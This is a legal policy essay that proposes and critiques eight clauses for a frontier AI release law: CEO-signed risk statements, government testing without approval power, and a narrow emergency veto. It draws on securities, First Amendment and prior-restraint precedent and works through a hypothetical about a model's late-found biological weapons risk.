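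Laws that require speech are often easier to defend than laws that forbid it. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have generally let governments make advertisers disclose uncontroversial facts, and "the government had no power to stop this release" looks like such a fact. A duty to publish reasons is harder to defend. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech. A developer might argue that having to explain why a risk of mass death is acceptable also forces it to state an opinion on a contested subject. The government could reply that it is asking about product safety. That seems the better argument, but no court has ruled on it.

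### Eight clauses for a frontier AI law

A statute that drew on these precedents might contain the following clauses, in plain words. "The Center" is CAISI.

1. **Decision.** The developer decides whether to release a covered model. It may not release the model until the Center reports its findings or 30 days have passed since a complete filing, whichever comes first.
2. **Signature.** Before release, the chief executive must sign a statement of the model's version, the terms of release, the known dangers and the reasons for accepting them. If the Center reports a new danger before release, the chief executive must sign again.
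3. **No approval.** No act of the Center is an approval of a model or a finding that it is safe.
4. **Claims.** In marketing, the developer may not state or imply that the Center has approved a model, or that the model is safe because the Center tested it. The developer may state that the Center tested the model if it links to the findings.
5. **Publication.** The Center must publish what it tested, what it found and what it did not test. The developer must publish its signed statement and its response before release. Both may leave out details that would help an attacker.
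6. **Silence.** If the Center does not report in time, the developer may release the model. The Center's silence is not evidence of safety and does not bar any later action.
7. **No immunity.** Compliance with this law does not bar or limit a claim for harm, and no contract may waive the law's duties.
8. **Emergency.** The commerce secretary may forbid a release for up to ten days on strong evidence that it would create a substantial risk of killing 100 or more people and that no milder measure would prevent this. The order must give written reasons. The developer may go to court at once, and only a court may extend the order.

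The first clause establishes, before anything goes wrong, that the developer made the decision. It also gives the testers time to work, but developers would lose up to a month of sales on each model, when those sales matter most. The clause could not stop a nervous developer from waiting for informal approval from officials, or stop officials from encouraging it to wait.

The signature requirement comes from the Securities Act, with one large change. Section 11 limits what a buyer can recover to the price of the shares, but the damage from a biological attack can't be limited in advance. A chief executive personally liable for all of it could not get insurance, and sensible people might refuse the job. It would be better to penalise the executive only for signing something false without reasonable inquiry, and to leave claims for the damage itself with the company. The executive should be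 able to rely on the Center's findings only for what the Center tested. Outside experts named in the statement should have to consent to how the developer describes their work, as accountants do.

The signature's main drawback is that it encourages defensive drafting. Lawyers would go over every sentence, and the statement might grow so long that outside readers couldn't find the argument. A signature also couldn't prevent an executive who had read everything from making an honest mistake.

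The third clause mostly helps courts. A judge could point to it if a developer told a jury that the government had found M safe. The clause is easy to include, but few customers will read it, and explanations have worked better than denials in experiments. The notice on M's sales page should therefore explain that the developer decided to release M and that the testers could not stop the release.

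The ban on claims reaches customers whom the third clause misses. Because it covers what a developer implies, someone at the agency would have to read advertisements and argue about borderline cases. Developers might also stop mentioning useful tests to avoid trouble, so the permission to mention a test with a link is meant to prevent this. The ban wouldn't stop journalists, politicians and satisfied customers from calling M approved.

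Publishing the findings lets outsiders check a developer's claims against them. The law should also state publicly which models it covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June 2026 executive order for lacking a public definition of a covered model and for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and apply it. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. The SEC releases staff comments no sooner than 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect, which is too late for anyone who bought on the first day. Clause 5 would require the findings to be published earlier. However, a published finding might show attackers where to look, and if officials withheld too much for that reason, readers would have little to judge.

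The clause on silence protects the developer from an understaffed agency and the public from the claim that officials had no objection. As with infant formula, though, outsiders could not tell from the silence whether anyone had looked. The SEC, which has dealt with a similar problem, writes to a company when its filing is too deficient to review and decided to publish those letters, according to its *Division to Release through EDGAR Serious Deficiencies Letters* (2018). The Center could likewise publish one line after each missed deadline, stating whether it had started, had not finished, or had received an incomplete filing, though this would not keep an untested model from reaching the public.

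Clause 7 leaves victims with whatever claims they already have. Developers would object that they get nothing in return for opening their models to testers, and some would stay out of a voluntary scheme. That objection matters less where the law makes testing compulsory. The clause could not help a victim who cannot trace an attack to M, or whose damages exceed what the developer can pay.

### Why the emergency power stands apart

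The last clause is a veto, so a law that contains it goes beyond review. Separating the veto from the testing is still useful. If the testers could forbid a release, any report they issued without an order forbidding it would look like permission. Giving that power to another official, with a stricter standard, lets the testers report an awkward result without having to decide what should happen next. The separation would be incomplete, since the Center belongs to the secretary's department.

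Courts would probably examine the power as a restraint on speech. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat limits on publishing weights or selling access as an "administrative prior restraint", a control that an agency applies before anyone speaks. They think such a control can be lawful with the right procedures, but that Congress would have to pass a new law granting the power. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

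The classic protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required a film censor to go to court quickly, bear the burden of proof there, and hold back the film only briefly in the meantime. Clause 8 follows that pattern by requiring the secretary to go to court after ten days.

Section 8A of the Securities Act is a rougher version. The SEC can order certain financial firms to stop a violation immediately, without a hearing if there is no time for one. The firm can then demand a hearing and go to court once the SEC has ruled. An AI developer needs a faster route, because it could lose the launch through a delay of a few weeks even if it won. The FRONTIER Act would be slower still, because it postpones most court review until a final order.

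With a power this narrow, the secretary will sometimes lack the evidence to stop a release that turns out to be catastrophic. The secretary also could not use it to recover weights that a developer had already published.

### A danger found two days before release

Suppose M's developer makes a complete filing on 1 March and plans to release M on 1 April. On 30 March, in 3 of 40 attempts, a CAISI tester gets M to correct a novice's mistake in a critical step towards a biological weapon. The developer's public service will have a filter that should block such conversations, but the testers have been working without it and cannot test it properly in two days.

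The Center reports the finding on the same day. The chief executive, who signed the release statement on 25 March, now has to sign again. She could postpone the release, offer M only to customers the company has checked, or release it as planned and explain why. If she writes that the filter will stop the problem, she will be signing an untested claim and may face a penalty for making no reasonable inquiry, which should make her hesitate.

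But she could also write, truthfully, that the filter is untested against this danger and that the company accepts the risk because it expects the filter to work. She could then legally release M on 1 April. The company could not advertise M as approved, customers could read the finding, and a victim's lawyer could use it later, but an attacker could still get access to M on the first day.

The secretary might not be able to act either. Three successes in 40 attempts without the filter may not be strong evidence of a substantial risk with the filter on, so a judge could reasonably refuse to extend the order. Congress could lower the standard and let the secretary forbid any release whose danger officials "cannot rule out". But no amount of testing rules out every danger, so the secretary could stop almost any model, and the emergency power would in effect be an approval requirement.

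This case also shows a flaw in the first clause. The waiting period ends when the Center reports, so if the testers reported promptly on 30 March, M could go on sale a day sooner. Officials who wanted more time would learn to delay reporting bad findings until the last day.

To fix this, the law could borrow from merger law and let the Center extend the waiting period once, by 14 days, if it reported a serious danger and described the test it needed to run. For M, the period would then end on 14 April. If the filter failed that test, the secretary would have much stronger evidence for an emergency order, and if it held, the developer could release M with a better argument than before. Officials might come to use the extension routinely, so the law should require them to publish how often they use it and forbid a second extension for the same model.

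The extension would still be a short veto, and a legislature should call it one. The hardest outcome would also remain possible. If the filter blocked 38 of 40 attempts, the testers might still be worried, but the secretary might lack the evidence for an order, and the developer could lawfully release M on 15 April.
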